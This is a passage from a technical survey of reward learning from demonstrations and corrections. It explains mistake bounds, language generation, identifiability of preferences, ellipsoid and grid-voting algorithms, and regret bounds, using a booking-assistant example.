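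There can be vastly more possible demonstrators than reward functions, because a reward function doesn't determine how a demonstrator chooses among acceptable answers. Suppose there are ten questions with three acceptable answers each, and a demonstrator chooses evenly from some nonempty subset of the acceptable answers to each question. There are 7 such subsets per question, so a single reward function allows 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, different demonstrators. The number is infinite if there are unlimited questions or if demonstrators can choose unevenly.

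Assuming a short list of reward functions is weaker than assuming a short list of demonstrators, in the sense that a guarantee based on the first assumption also holds under the second, but not the reverse. The argument needs correct demonstrations, because otherwise the demonstrator might give an answer that is incorrect under the target reward function.

Learning to answer correctly doesn't require learning to imitate the demonstrator, which can be harder. Suppose the list contains a single reward function, and it accepts every answer to every question. The learner needs no data to answer correctly, because every answer is correct. But it can never learn to imitate a particular demonstrator, whose answer to an unseen question could be anything.

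A short list of reward functions is plausibly the more realistic assumption for mathematical proofs. This is less obvious for a poem or a letter of condolence, where describing how to write a good one may be no harder than describing how to judge one.

### Generating new strings from an unknown language

In the general form of Kleinberg and colleagues' language problem, the unknown language is one of N infinite sets of strings. Each time the learner (here called a generator) outputs a string, an adversary shows it a new string from the true language, which the generator may not output later. Nobody tells the generator whether its own strings were valid.

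This is close to learning from demonstrations, with the adversary's strings as the demonstrations. Kleinberg and colleagues translate one problem into the other by making the list of strings shown so far part of the task. Each language becomes a reward function that accepts a string if it belongs to the language and isn't on the list. If the whole game were instead treated as one question asked repeatedly, the learner could repeat the first string it saw forever and never be wrong. With the list included, any learner for demonstrations becomes a generator with the same mistake bound, and the weight rule makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

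The rule also does well at making its last mistake early, which was the aim of earlier research on the problem. If an unused string belongs to every language consistent with the adversary's strings, it has all the remaining weight, so the rule outputs it or another such string and makes no mistake. The rule can therefore make a mistake only after the adversary has shown every string that the consistent languages share.

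The closure dimension of a list of languages is the largest finite number of strings that any group of them has in common. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it limits both the number of mistakes and the time of the last one, though these counts can shift by one depending on who moves first. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most the smaller of the closure dimension and log₂ N rounded down. On finite lists, the generator can both make few mistakes and make its last one early.

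Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that log₂ N is the best possible bound that depends only on N. For N = 8, they label the languages with three binary digits, from 000 to 111. They also label some strings with one, two or three digits, and each of these strings belongs to the languages whose labels begin with the string's label. For example, the string labelled 1 belongs to the four languages from 100 to 111, and the string labelled 10 belongs to 100 and 101. Each language also has infinitely many strings that no other language contains.

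The generator's first string cannot belong both to a language that begins with 0 and to one that begins with 1. If it belongs to a language that begins with 0, the adversary shows the string labelled 1, so the generator was wrong and four languages remain. The same happens with the second and third digits. After three rounds, one language is left and the generator has made three mistakes.

This lower bound also applies to learning from demonstrations, because of the translation. If a learner could guarantee fewer than log₂ N (rounded down) mistakes on every list of N reward functions, it would give a generator with the same guarantee on every list of N languages, which is impossible. The weight rule is therefore optimal in the worst case.

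### What decides how many mistakes are necessary

Many lists are easier than the worst list of the same length, as the hotel example showed. The Littlestone dimension measures this difficulty exactly for learners that are told of their errors. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) gives the corresponding measure for learning from demonstrations, for any candidate set and any finite number of possible answers. It compares three kinds of feedback, in which the learner sees one correct answer, one correct answer and whether its own answer was right, or all the correct answers.

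Each kind has its own dimension, which equals the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee. As before, the adversary's plan is a tree. Each node has a task and a branch for each answer the learner might give, and each branch has the demonstration that the adversary then shows. When the learner is told of its errors, a plan forces d mistakes only if, for every path, some candidate accepts all the demonstrations and rejects all d of the learner's answers.

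When the learner isn't told of its errors, the paths can be longer. Each path still needs a candidate that accepts all the demonstrations, but it only has to reject at least d of the learner's answers along the path. The dimension is the largest d for which such a plan exists. If it is finite, a learner can make at most that many mistakes on a sequence of any length. If it is infinite, no deterministic learner has a mistake bound.

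The canteen example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are eight suspect ingredients, and every menu has two dishes, each containing one of them. If the woman reports errors, the assistant makes at most one mistake, because the first report identifies the ingredient.

If the woman only leaves receipts, an adversary can arrange a knockout tournament. The first four menus pair off the eight ingredients. Each time, the assistant suggests one dish and the woman buys the other, which clears the ingredient in the dish she bought. The four ingredients the assistant suggested stay on the list, and the next two menus pair them off. The last menu pairs the two that are left. After seven lunches, one ingredient remains, and the assistant has suggested it three times. The other four suggestions were harmless, but nobody could have known that at the time. With N ingredients, where N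 is a power of 2, the same tournament forces log₂ N mistakes, compared with one when the woman reports errors.

The adversary in the tournament keeps a separate tally of mistakes for each ingredient and makes sure that the survivor has a high one, without deciding in advance which suggestions will count as mistakes. The definition by Pour and colleagues includes such tallies, so it also applies to a game that is already under way. This is why a learner can achieve the bound. If the adversary could raise the dimension with some demonstration after every possible answer, it could combine its plans for those answers into a single plan with a d higher than the dimension. But the dimension is by definition the highest d that any plan can have. So there is always an answer after which the dimension cannot rise, and a learner that always gives such an answer never makes more mistakes than the initial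 dimension.

Kleinberg and colleagues list finding a similar measure for language generation as an open question. The result for demonstrations doesn't directly answer it, because a generator can choose from infinitely many strings.

These results assume that the target is on the list. To drop this assumption, Pour and colleagues compare the learner's mistakes with the number of rounds in which the best candidate has the wrong set of acceptable answers. If the learner sees only demonstrations, the excess can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even with three candidates and a dimension of 1. If the learner is also told whether its answer was right, the excess grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

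They also criticise Joshi and colleagues for judging the learner in this case by the candidate that accepts the most demonstrations. That candidate may simply accept too much. For example, a reward function that accepts every dish fits every receipt, but under it no suggestion would count as a mistake.

The newest result for random samples is in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), which allows infinite candidate sets but assumes that no question has more than a fixed number ℓ of correct answers. In one of its examples, the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3. Under every candidate but one, the correct answers to each question are 1 and either 2 or 3, and the choice between 2 and 3 can vary in any way from question to question. Under the remaining candidate, the correct answers to every question are 2 and 3.

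If the learner can try the answer 1 once and hear whether it was right, it has solved the problem, because it can keep answering 1 if it was right and switch to 2 if it was wrong. But if a demonstrator never gives the answer 1, no number of demonstrations will reveal whether the target is the exceptional candidate, since the learner sees a mixture of 2s and 3s either way. Answering 1 is always wrong if the target is the exceptional candidate, and guessing between 2 and 3 on new questions can often be wrong if it isn't.

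A learner that sees only answers accepted by several candidates has to satisfy all of those candidates. Hanneke and colleagues therefore look at combinations of up to ℓ + 1 candidates, where a combination accepts only the answers that all its members accept. For any finite number of possible answers, learning from demonstrations is possible exactly when a learner that sees the complete sets of correct answers could learn these combinations. In the example, combining the exceptional candidate with one of the others leaves a single correct answer per question, either 2 or 3 in an arbitrary pattern, which no learner can learn from a sample.

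Even when learning is possible, it can take many demonstrations. For some infinite candidate sets, the number needed grows like (1/ε)^ℓ, where ε is the error rate and ℓ is the number of correct answers per question. A learner that sees every correct answer to each question needs only about 1/ε examples. With three correct answers per question, halving the error rate takes about eight times as many demonstrations. For a finite list of candidates, the guarantee of Joshi and colleagues rules this out, and halving the error rate takes about twice as many.

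## Making few mistakes compared with identifying the reward function

As the train example showed, a learner can stop making mistakes while several candidates are still consistent. In the extreme case, the woman makes the same journey every Monday and the timetable never changes. After one correction, the assistant can book the train she named every week and make no more mistakes. Amin and colleagues use a case of this kind to show that a learner can behave perfectly while knowing very little about the reward function, since infinitely many reward functions would make that train the best choice.

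Identification would still be useful, because it would tell the woman when she can stop checking, which a mistake bound cannot do.

### Number of mistakes and time of the last mistake

In the two-language example of Kleinberg and colleagues, the generator can make its only mistake when it runs out of strings that the two languages share, however many there are. Until then, both languages fit everything the adversary has shown, so a generator that has produced a million valid strings may have no more information about which language is the true one than at the start. Guessing earlier would not help, because the generator would get no information about whether the guess was right.

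On finite lists, the weight rule makes few mistakes and stops making them early, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that on some infinite lists no generator can do both. One of their methods makes at most 3 log₂ i + log₂(π²/6) mistakes if the target is the i-th language, which is at most 17 mistakes for the fiftieth. Another gives priority to languages early in the list. Its last mistake comes no later than round i − 1 or round m + 1, whichever is later, where m is the largest finite number of strings that the target shares with any group of earlier languages. However, the bound on its total mistakes grows in proportion to i.

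The proof that no method can have both advantages uses strings arranged in numbered blocks. The first language contains all of block 1. The second contains the first 10 strings of block 1 and all of block 2. The third contains the first 10 strings of block 1, the first 100 of block 2 and all of block 3. Later languages follow the same pattern, and the number of shared strings grows tenfold with each block.

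The adversary shows the 10 shared strings of block 1, then the 100 of block 2, then the 1,000 of block 3. The generator can then continue with block 3, which is right only if the target is the third language, or move on to a later block, which is right only if the target is a later language. If it moves on, the adversary makes the third language the target. The generator has then made a mistake after 1,110 strings, although the third language shares only 110 strings with the earlier ones. The adversary can make the ratio between these two numbers as large as it likes by starting with a large enough number instead of 10.

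If the generator always stays with the current block, the adversary can continue to block 50 and make the fiftieth language the target. The generator will then have made 49 mistakes, one at the end of each earlier block. A learner with an infinite list of candidates may therefore have to either make more mistakes or make its last mistake later.

### Which differences between reward functions matter

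Amin and colleagues define exactly what it would mean to identify a reward function. In their model, a task consists of an environment and a task reward. The environment has a finite number of states and specifies where the person may start and how likely each action is to lead to each state. Each state s has a known task reward R(s) and an unknown personal reward θ(s). The person wants the plan with the highest total of θ + R, where later rewards count for less.

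The value of a plan is the sum, over all states, of the reward in each state times the share of time the plan spends there, with later times given less weight. When the person demonstrates her best plan, the learner sees its shares.

Two personal reward functions θ and θ′ are behaviourally equivalent if, for every environment and every task reward, they make the same plans optimal. Amin and colleagues prove that this holds if and only if θ − θ′ is the same number in every state.

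The shares of time add up to 1, so adding a constant c to the reward in every state adds c to the value of every plan and leaves the order of the plans unchanged. This is one half of the proof.

For the other half, suppose the difference is not constant. If the task reward is R = −θ′, a person with reward θ′ gets zero in every state and finds all plans equally good. A person with reward θ gets θ − θ′, which is higher in some state j than in some state i. In an environment where she can either stay in i or move to j for good, she prefers to move. The two reward functions therefore have different sets of optimal plans in this task.

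Doubling the unknown reward function changes behaviour here, although it wouldn't if there were no task reward. Suppose a discourteous shortcut is worth 1.5 in task reward. A driver who values courtesy at 1 takes it, but one who values courtesy at 2 doesn't. Since the learner knows the task reward, it can measure the unknown reward against it.

Amin and colleagues call any ambiguity between equivalent reward functions "merely representational". They remove it by choosing one reference state and setting its personal reward to zero.

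### Identification when the learner chooses the tasks

Suppose the woman would pay somewhere between nothing and £64 extra for a quiet room. The assistant can ask her to choose between two rooms that differ only in noise and price. If she takes the quiet one for £32 more, the assistant tries £48 next; if not, it tries £16. Each choice halves the range, so after six choices the assistant has narrowed the value she puts on quiet to a £1 range.

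Amin and colleagues apply this binary search to all states at once. In each state except the reference state, the person can stay forever or move to the reference state, where the total reward is zero. She stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. The starting state is random, so the share of time spent in each state during a demonstration reveals her choice there. The learner then adjusts the task rewards and halves the range for each state again.

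If personal rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find each one to within 0.01. For a general accuracy ε, the number of demonstrations is of the order log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. Counting demonstrations understates the person's effort, however, because a single demonstration in an environment with a thousand states contains 999 separate choices.

The method also needs complete control over the tasks. Amin and colleagues consider the case where the environment is fixed and the learner can change only the task reward. They describe each action by d features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. Part of each weight is known and comes from the task, and the rest is the person's own.

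Suppose a hotel has only two kinds of room, noisy ones with a shared bathroom and quiet ones with a private bathroom. However much the assistant varies the surcharges for quiet and for a private bathroom, the woman's choices reveal only their combined value to her. If the hotel also has a quiet room with a shared bathroom, the assistant can find each value separately.

To measure this variety, Amin and colleagues put the features of the K available actions into a table with one column per action, subtract the average column from each, and take the d-th largest singular value of the result. They call this number the spread. It is zero if some combination of the features has the same value for every action, in which case the person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward for that combination. If the spread is positive, some sequence of task rewards, whose length is of the order d² log(d/ε),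 brings every estimated weight to within

ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread

of the true one. The less the actions vary, the less accurate the estimate. This theorem shows only that a suitable sequence exists, and it also relies on the learner breaking ties in a way that produces mistakes.

When the learner cannot choose its tasks, Amin and colleagues can still bound its mistakes, but they cannot guarantee that it identifies the reward function. They do show that if no possible task could lead to another mistake, the learner's estimate for every feature must be within ε, the tolerance for mistakes, of the true value. Suppose one estimate is off by more than ε. A task reward can cancel the learner's current estimates, so that every action looks equally good to it. If one action has only that feature and another has none, their true values differ by more than ε, and the learner may take the worse one.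 But a learner that cannot choose its tasks may never face the ones that would expose its remaining errors, so it may never identify the reward function.

### Identification from a finite list

For a finite candidate set, whether the assistant can identify the target depends on which tasks occur. Assume again that each candidate has exactly one best action in each task, and that the assistant learns the target's best action in every round because the woman either corrects its choice or accepts it. Then the assistant can identify the target, whichever candidate that is, if and only if, for every pair of candidates, at least one task occurs in which their best actions differ.

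If the condition holds, every wrong candidate eventually disagrees with the target, and the assistant deletes it when that happens. If the condition fails, two candidates agree in every task that occurs. The woman would give the same feedback whichever of them was the target, so the assistant can't tell them apart.

Identifying the reward function can take a long time even when the mistake bound is small. In the example with a thousand hotels, one of them bad, the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake. But each good hotel that the colleague suggests rules out just one candidate, so the assistant may need 999 suggestions before it knows which hotel to avoid, and it may get there without making a mistake.

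When several actions are acceptable, a learner can tell two candidates apart only if they disagree and the feedback shows the disagreement. The strict and lenient candidates in Joshi and colleagues' example disagreed about every question, yet the demonstrations fitted both.

### What unlimited data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to all reward functions in a given environment. It treats each source of feedback as a function f, where f(R) is the data that a person with reward function R would produce if the learner could collect an unlimited amount. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂, so the reward function is only partially identifiable.

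For example, suppose the woman always prefers an express to a slow train, and a slow train to a cancelled one. Even after she had compared these outcomes a million times, we couldn't tell whether she would choose the slow train or an express with a 10% risk of cancellation. Her choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, and we can learn only their order from error-free comparisons.

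Her answers can contain more information if she sometimes errs. In the usual model of human comparisons, the person picks the better option more reliably when the difference in total reward is larger, so the learner can work out the difference from how often she picks each option. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between sequences of events of any length, determine the reward for every step that is possible in the environment. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, and other kinds of error may not reveal the sizes of the differences.

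Combining two sources of feedback helps if each separates some reward functions that the other doesn't. But Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment. Data from several environments seems more promising, which fits the results of Amin and colleagues.

### Observing a person who is still learning

Watching what someone does can reveal even less if she is still learning what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees a person's choices but not how much she enjoys them. They assume she is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average reward she loses per round, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero.

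If the observer only wants to know her favourite, it can assume she still prefers whatever she chose last time. With rewards between 0 and 1, an assistant that copies her last choice loses at most 1 more in total than she does. If her choices depend on the state she is in, the assistant can copy her last choice in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

Finding the rest of her reward function is impossible in general. Suppose the woman has soup for lunch every day. She may like all the dishes equally, or soup may be worth 1 to her and everything else 0. She loses nothing by always having soup under either reward function, so her behaviour fits both. However many lunches the observer sees, its guess will be wrong by a fixed amount under at least one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that, in general, a no-regret learner's behaviour reveals only its preferred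 action in each state.

They reach a different result for a person whose choices settle into a random pattern in which the probability of choosing a dish is proportional to e^(β × its reward). Here β measures how reliably she chooses what she likes. If β is 1 and she has soup on 60% of days, curry on 30% and salad on 10%, then soup's reward is ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than curry's, and curry's is ln 3 (about 1.10) higher than salad's. Under their assumptions about how quickly she learns, the observer's average error tends to zero, but the observer has to know β and she has to keep eating salad occasionally, even though she likes it least.

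### Separating what a person wants from how she decides

The results so far assume a known link between the reward function and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn when that link is unknown. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her rationality, habits and biases. The observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation, but not which parts of her behaviour come from the reward function and which from the planner.

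Suppose the woman takes the 6.40 train every Monday. She may like early trains and plan well, or hate them and book the 6.40 out of habit. In principle, she may even hate them and have a planner that always picks what she likes least. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever reward function it is given. Observing her in more tasks doesn't necessarily help, since a planner can account for her behaviour in those as well.

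An assistant that knows nothing about the reward function can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Suppose it has to choose between two trains, each with a reward between −1 and 1. In the worst case, it takes a train worth −1 when the other is worth 1, so its regret is 2. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret in that case is still 1. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that, for every way of acting, some reward function makes the regret at least half as large as it could possibly be.

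Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy by measuring the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The following pairs all explain the woman's behaviour:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
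- Both of these are reversed, so that she is penalised for doing what she does and her planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can construct each of these pairs from a description of her behaviour. No pair that explains her behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour, because a short program can also work out the behaviour from the pair. So these absurd explanations are among the simplest. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner gives a pair that is almost equally simple.

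Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the person's biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate. They call this a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. All these comparisons depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character description.

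They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

The halving algorithm relies on such an assumption when it treats a correction as the action the woman wants. A designer could avoid the assumption by listing N pairs of reward function and planner instead of N reward functions. The algorithm would then make at most log₂ N errors in predicting what she does, but this would not limit how many times it acts against her wishes. For example, it could predict every Monday's booking without determining whether she likes early trains.

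### When it is enough to get the behaviour right

Skalse and colleagues defend partial identification by pointing out that if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use, it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. Someone who wants an assistant to book trains doesn't need it to know exactly how many points she gives each train. In their framework, most sources of feedback are enough to find a best plan in the environment where the learner collected the data. The main exception is error-free comparisons, for the reason illustrated earlier by the risk of cancellation.

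This defence works if the assistant only has to imitate the woman, because all of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs lead to the same behaviour. It doesn't work if the assistant is supposed to do better than she does, for instance by correcting her bad habits, because the pairs then imply different choices of train.

The defence also fails when new options appear or old ones disappear. The assistant that has seen the woman eat soup every day has no basis for choosing between curry and salad when the soup runs out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly warn that knowing only the best action may not be very useful in practice, since a learned reward function may have to guide behaviour in a different environment.

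Candidates that agree on the best option can come to disagree when the options stay the same but the chances of their outcomes change. Suppose a fast route has a tight connection, which the woman catches half the time. One candidate gives her 10 points for catching it and −6 for missing it. Another gives her 2 points either way. Both rate a slower direct train at 5. The fast route is worth 2 on average under both candidates, so both recommend the direct train, and her bookings can't distinguish between them. Then a new timetable raises the chance of catching the connection to 90%. The fast route is now worth 8.4 on average under the first candidate and still 2 under the second, so the first recommends the fast route and the second still recommends the direct train.

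Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen at once in every situation where the new environment's probabilities differ from the old one's. Whatever average rewards we assign to the actions in those situations, some reward function has exactly those averages and still fits all the old data. The result holds for demonstrations of a best plan and for any other feedback that depends only on the expected value of each action. It requires reward functions that can depend on how an action turns out, as in the example. A learner could avoid the problem there by asking the woman to compare a caught connection with a missed one.

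Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest choosing a reward function with its intended use in mind. They imagine a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. Either he always drives fast or he speeds only when he is late, and the task is to predict his speed on a day when he has plenty of time. The first explanation predicts 100 km/h and the second 50, so choosing the wrong one gives an error of 50. Predicting 75 matches neither explanation but minimises the worst possible error, reducing it to 25.

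The compromise works because the error is measured by how far the predicted speed is from the actual speed. If the task were to drive the car for him, 75 km/h would be too slow for a man who always likes to go fast and illegal for one who prefers to keep to the limit when he can.

If the woman keeps correcting the assistant, the remaining ambiguity does little harm. Under the conditions of the halving algorithm, the two candidates left after the first Monday can lead to only one more mistake. But if she stops giving feedback before the two candidates disagree about a timetable, the assistant may keep following the wrong one, possibly repeating the same mistake every week.

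## From finite lists to infinite classes of reward functions

Many natural candidate sets are infinite. Suppose the assistant knows that the woman accepts any hotel room up to some maximum price, but the maximum could be any amount between £0 and £200, including fractions of a penny. Then N is infinite, and so is the bound of log₂ N mistakes. The proof fails too, because halving an infinite set can still leave infinitely many candidates.

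Some infinite sets are still easy to learn. In the example with one bad hotel, the learner needed only one mistake to learn which hotel was bad, however many hotels there were. The maximum price is harder to learn because an adversary can always force another mistake.

### Endless mistakes with the target in the set

With a thousand possible maximum prices, the adversary could force 9 mistakes by always suggesting a room in the middle of the remaining range. Suppose a colleague uses the same strategy here, starting with a room for £100. Each mistake still halves the range, but the range always contains infinitely many maximum prices that agree with everything the woman has said, even after ten mistakes, when it is only about 20p wide.

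The adversary can continue for any number of rounds and then choose a maximum price that makes all the answers true. The Littlestone dimension of this set is therefore infinite, and no deterministic learner has a mistake bound, even though the target is in the set. A learner that guesses at random would still be wrong about half the time.

If the woman's limit and the room prices are all whole pence, there are only about 20,000 candidates and the bound is 14 mistakes. There is no finite bound if room prices can be arbitrarily close to her limit. By the tenth round, the assistant is wrong about a room within 20p of that limit. She may hardly care about this mistake, but it counts as much as the first. To get a finite bound, we can ignore such small losses, assume that prices are never that close to the limit, or put the candidates in an order of priority.

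### The ellipsoid algorithm

Amin and colleagues ignore losses within a tolerance ε. In their setting with d features, the unknown weights that the person gives to the features are each between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of an action's features add up to at most 1.

Each possible reward function is a point in d-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each coefficient. The learner surrounds the remaining possibilities with an ellipsoid, which is a sphere stretched or squashed in some directions:

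1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the possible reward functions.
2. In each task, take the action that is best under the reward function at the centre of the ellipsoid.
3. If the person is satisfied, keep the ellipsoid as it is.
4. If she names a better action, cut the ellipsoid in half through its centre. Keep the half in which her action has at least as large an advantage over the learner's action as it has at the centre.
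5. Replace the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains this half.

The learner always keeps the half that contains the target. Under the target, the person's action is better than the learner's by more than ε. It is no better under the reward function at the centre, because the learner chose the best action for that function. The known task reward adds the same amount to both comparisons, so it doesn't affect the result.

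The new ellipsoid must be larger than the half it encloses. By a standard result from linear programming, its volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one. With ten features (d = 10), this factor is about 0.956, so each mistake removes at least 4.4% of the volume.

The volume cannot shrink forever, because the cuts also spare every reward function close to the target. If each coefficient is within ε/2 of the true one, the advantage of one action over another changes by at most ε, which isn't enough to put that reward function on the wrong side of a cut. Amin and colleagues show that the ellipsoid therefore always has at least the volume of a ball of radius ε/4. It starts as a ball of radius √d. The volume can thus fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)ᵈ, and the number of mistakes is at most

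2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes. Halving the tolerance adds about 150, while doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the number of available actions. This matters because an action can be a complete plan of behaviour, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations they cover.

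The bound assumes that the person demonstrates her whole plan, including how much time it spends in each state. If she shows only a single run, chance events can mislead the learner. Amin and colleagues deal with this by having her start from the state where the learner went wrong, and by making one cut per batch of mistakes instead of one per mistake. With ten states, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives batches of 34. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound then grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε).

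### Whether the number of mistakes must grow with d²

Amin and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d log(1/ε). Their adversary plays the maximum-price game with each coefficient in turn. The learner must choose between doing nothing and taking an action with a single feature. The adversary sets the task reward so that the right choice depends on whether the coefficient is in the upper or lower half of its remaining range. Any learner is wrong about half the time, so one pass through the d features produces about d/2 mistakes. The adversary can make about log₂(1/ε) passes before the losses fall within the tolerance. In the example with ten features, this gives roughly 17 mistakes, far below 1,065.

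The extra factor of d in the upper bound comes from replacing each half with an ellipsoid. We can avoid it by keeping the exact region of possible reward functions and acting on its centre of gravity. By Grünbaum's theorem, any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side, so each mistake removes at least that fraction of the region, whatever the number of features. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses the same theorem for a related problem.

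The rest of the volume argument works as before. The region begins as a cube with sides of length 2, and it always contains a cube with sides of length ε/2. This gives at most about 2.18 d ln(4/ε) mistakes, or 80 in the example. The upper and lower bounds now both grow in proportion to d log(1/ε), which removes the gap between d² and d. However, finding a centre of gravity takes much more computation than updating an ellipsoid.

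### Why a fine grid is not enough

It may be easier to replace the infinite set with a fine grid and run the halving algorithm on that. For the maximum price, the grid could contain every whole number of pounds from 0 to 200. That makes 201 candidates, so the bound should be 7 mistakes if the true maximum is one of them.

Suppose the woman's real maximum is £120.30. The colleague suggests a room for £120.20, the assistant declines, and she objects. Her correction deletes the £120 candidate, the closest to her real maximum, and every lower one. The colleague then suggests a room for £120.50. All the remaining candidates accept it, so the assistant does too. The woman objects again, and the list is empty after two mistakes. A finer grid has the same problem unless it contains the exact maximum, because an adversary can choose a price between the maximum and the nearest grid point.

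With several features, the same thing happens when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose the assistant books a bad room and the woman names room A, which she likes very slightly more than room B. The grid candidate closest to the target may rank B above A. The halving algorithm then deletes this candidate, even though she would have liked its choice almost as much as A. To prevent this, the learner needs a tolerance when it decides which candidates to delete, as well as a tolerance for its own mistakes.

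*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) adds this second tolerance. An action's gap is the best available reward minus the action's own reward. The paper uses a grid of candidate reward functions fine enough that, for every possible target, some candidate gives every action a gap within ε of its true gap. Each candidate in the grid accepts an action if the action's gap under that candidate is at most ε.

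A demonstration has a true gap of zero, so the target's neighbour on the grid always accepts it. If the neighbour also accepts the learner's action, that action's true gap is at most 2ε. The learner can therefore use the weight rule of Joshi and colleagues, which doubles the weight of candidates that accept the demonstration but reject the learner's action. Every round with a true gap above 2ε doubles the neighbour's weight, and the total weight never grows, so the number of such rounds is at most the base-2 logarithm of the grid's size. This bound holds even if nobody tells the learner about its errors.

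For the maximum price, suppose the loss is the difference between the room's price and the woman's maximum. If the grid consists of the 200 midpoints £0.50, £1.50 and so on, every possible maximum is within 50p of a candidate. The assistant's loss then exceeds £1 in at most 7 rounds.

The same method applies to the setting of Amin and colleagues. For a tolerance of 0.1, 40 values per coefficient are enough, which gives 40¹⁰ candidates with ten features. The following table compares the three bounds.

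| Method | Bound on mistakes | Ten features, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoids | 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) | about 1,065 |
| Centre of gravity | 2.18 d ln(4/ε) | about 80 |
| Vote on a grid | d log₂(4/ε) | about 53 |

The vote has the best bound, but it must store a weight for each of about 10^16 candidates, while the ellipsoid algorithm stores only the centre and shape of one ellipsoid.

A grid also works only if the reward functions change gradually. Suppose the woman rejects every train that leaves before a certain time, and one that leaves a second too early is as bad as one that leaves at dawn. For any two different cut-off times, some train is fully acceptable under one and fully unacceptable under the other. So no finite grid contains a close match for every cut-off, and tolerating small losses doesn't help because all unacceptable trains are equally bad.

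### Limiting the total loss

With a tolerance, small losses don't count as mistakes, but they can add up over time. Regret includes them. It is the total reward the learner loses compared with taking the best action in every round. In the maximum-price game, the first mistake costs at most £100, the second at most £50, and the limit halves each time, so the total loss stays below £200 even though the number of mistakes has no limit. A limit on regret also limits serious mistakes, because a learner with a regret of at most R can lose more than ε in at most R/ε rounds.

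Gollapudi and colleagues study regret in a problem they call contextual recommendation. For example, a map service suggests a route without knowing how the user weighs travel time, traffic, turns and distance, and then sees which route the user took. They assume the user always takes the best route, and they keep a region of possible coefficients, as in the centre-of-gravity method above. Other researchers call essentially the same problem online inverse linear optimization.

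For a service used for T rounds, one of their algorithms enlarges the region by 1/T in every direction and acts on the centre of gravity of the result. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) summarises the proof. Every round with a loss of at least 1/T shrinks the enlarged region by a constant factor. The region's volume can fall only by a factor of about Tᵈ in total, so the number of such rounds is of the order d log T. The other rounds together lose at most 1, so the regret is also of the order d log T.

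This bound grows slowly but without limit as T increases. Gollapudi and colleagues also have an algorithm whose regret never exceeds a fixed limit, but the limit they prove is on the order of d^(2(d+1)). With ten features, that is 10²², so the bound that grows with T is smaller for any number of journeys a person could make.

Both results depend on the user revealing the best route. Gollapudi and colleagues also consider a user who instead picks a route at least as good as those suggested. If the service suggests two routes at a time and the number of possible routes is exponential in d, in some cases every algorithm has regret either exponential in d or proportional to T.

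At the start of 2026, researchers still didn't know whether a fixed bound could be polynomial in d. In *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Oki and Sakaue (2026) proved a bound of order d log d, but only for action sets with a special combinatorial structure. Dewasurendra then removed this restriction by combining the votes of grids at every resolution.

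In this version, the coarsest grid has half the initial weight, the next has a quarter, and so on. Each grid contains a neighbour of the target, and that neighbour limits the number of losses above a certain size. With each finer grid, that size halves and the limit rises by only a fixed amount, so the total loss stays finite. The grids must share one vote because separate votes could favour different actions, and the learner can take only one.

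If the coefficient vector and each action's feature vector have length at most 1, Dewasurendra's formula limits the regret to about 98 for ten features. He also tested the method with two features against an adversary that looked for the learner's worst current error in each of 512 rounds. The average total loss was 2.07, compared with 88.9 for a learner with a single tolerance of 1/4 and 21.3 for one with a single tolerance of 1/32. Each learner faced its own adversary, so the tasks weren't identical, but the results show how much small losses can add up.

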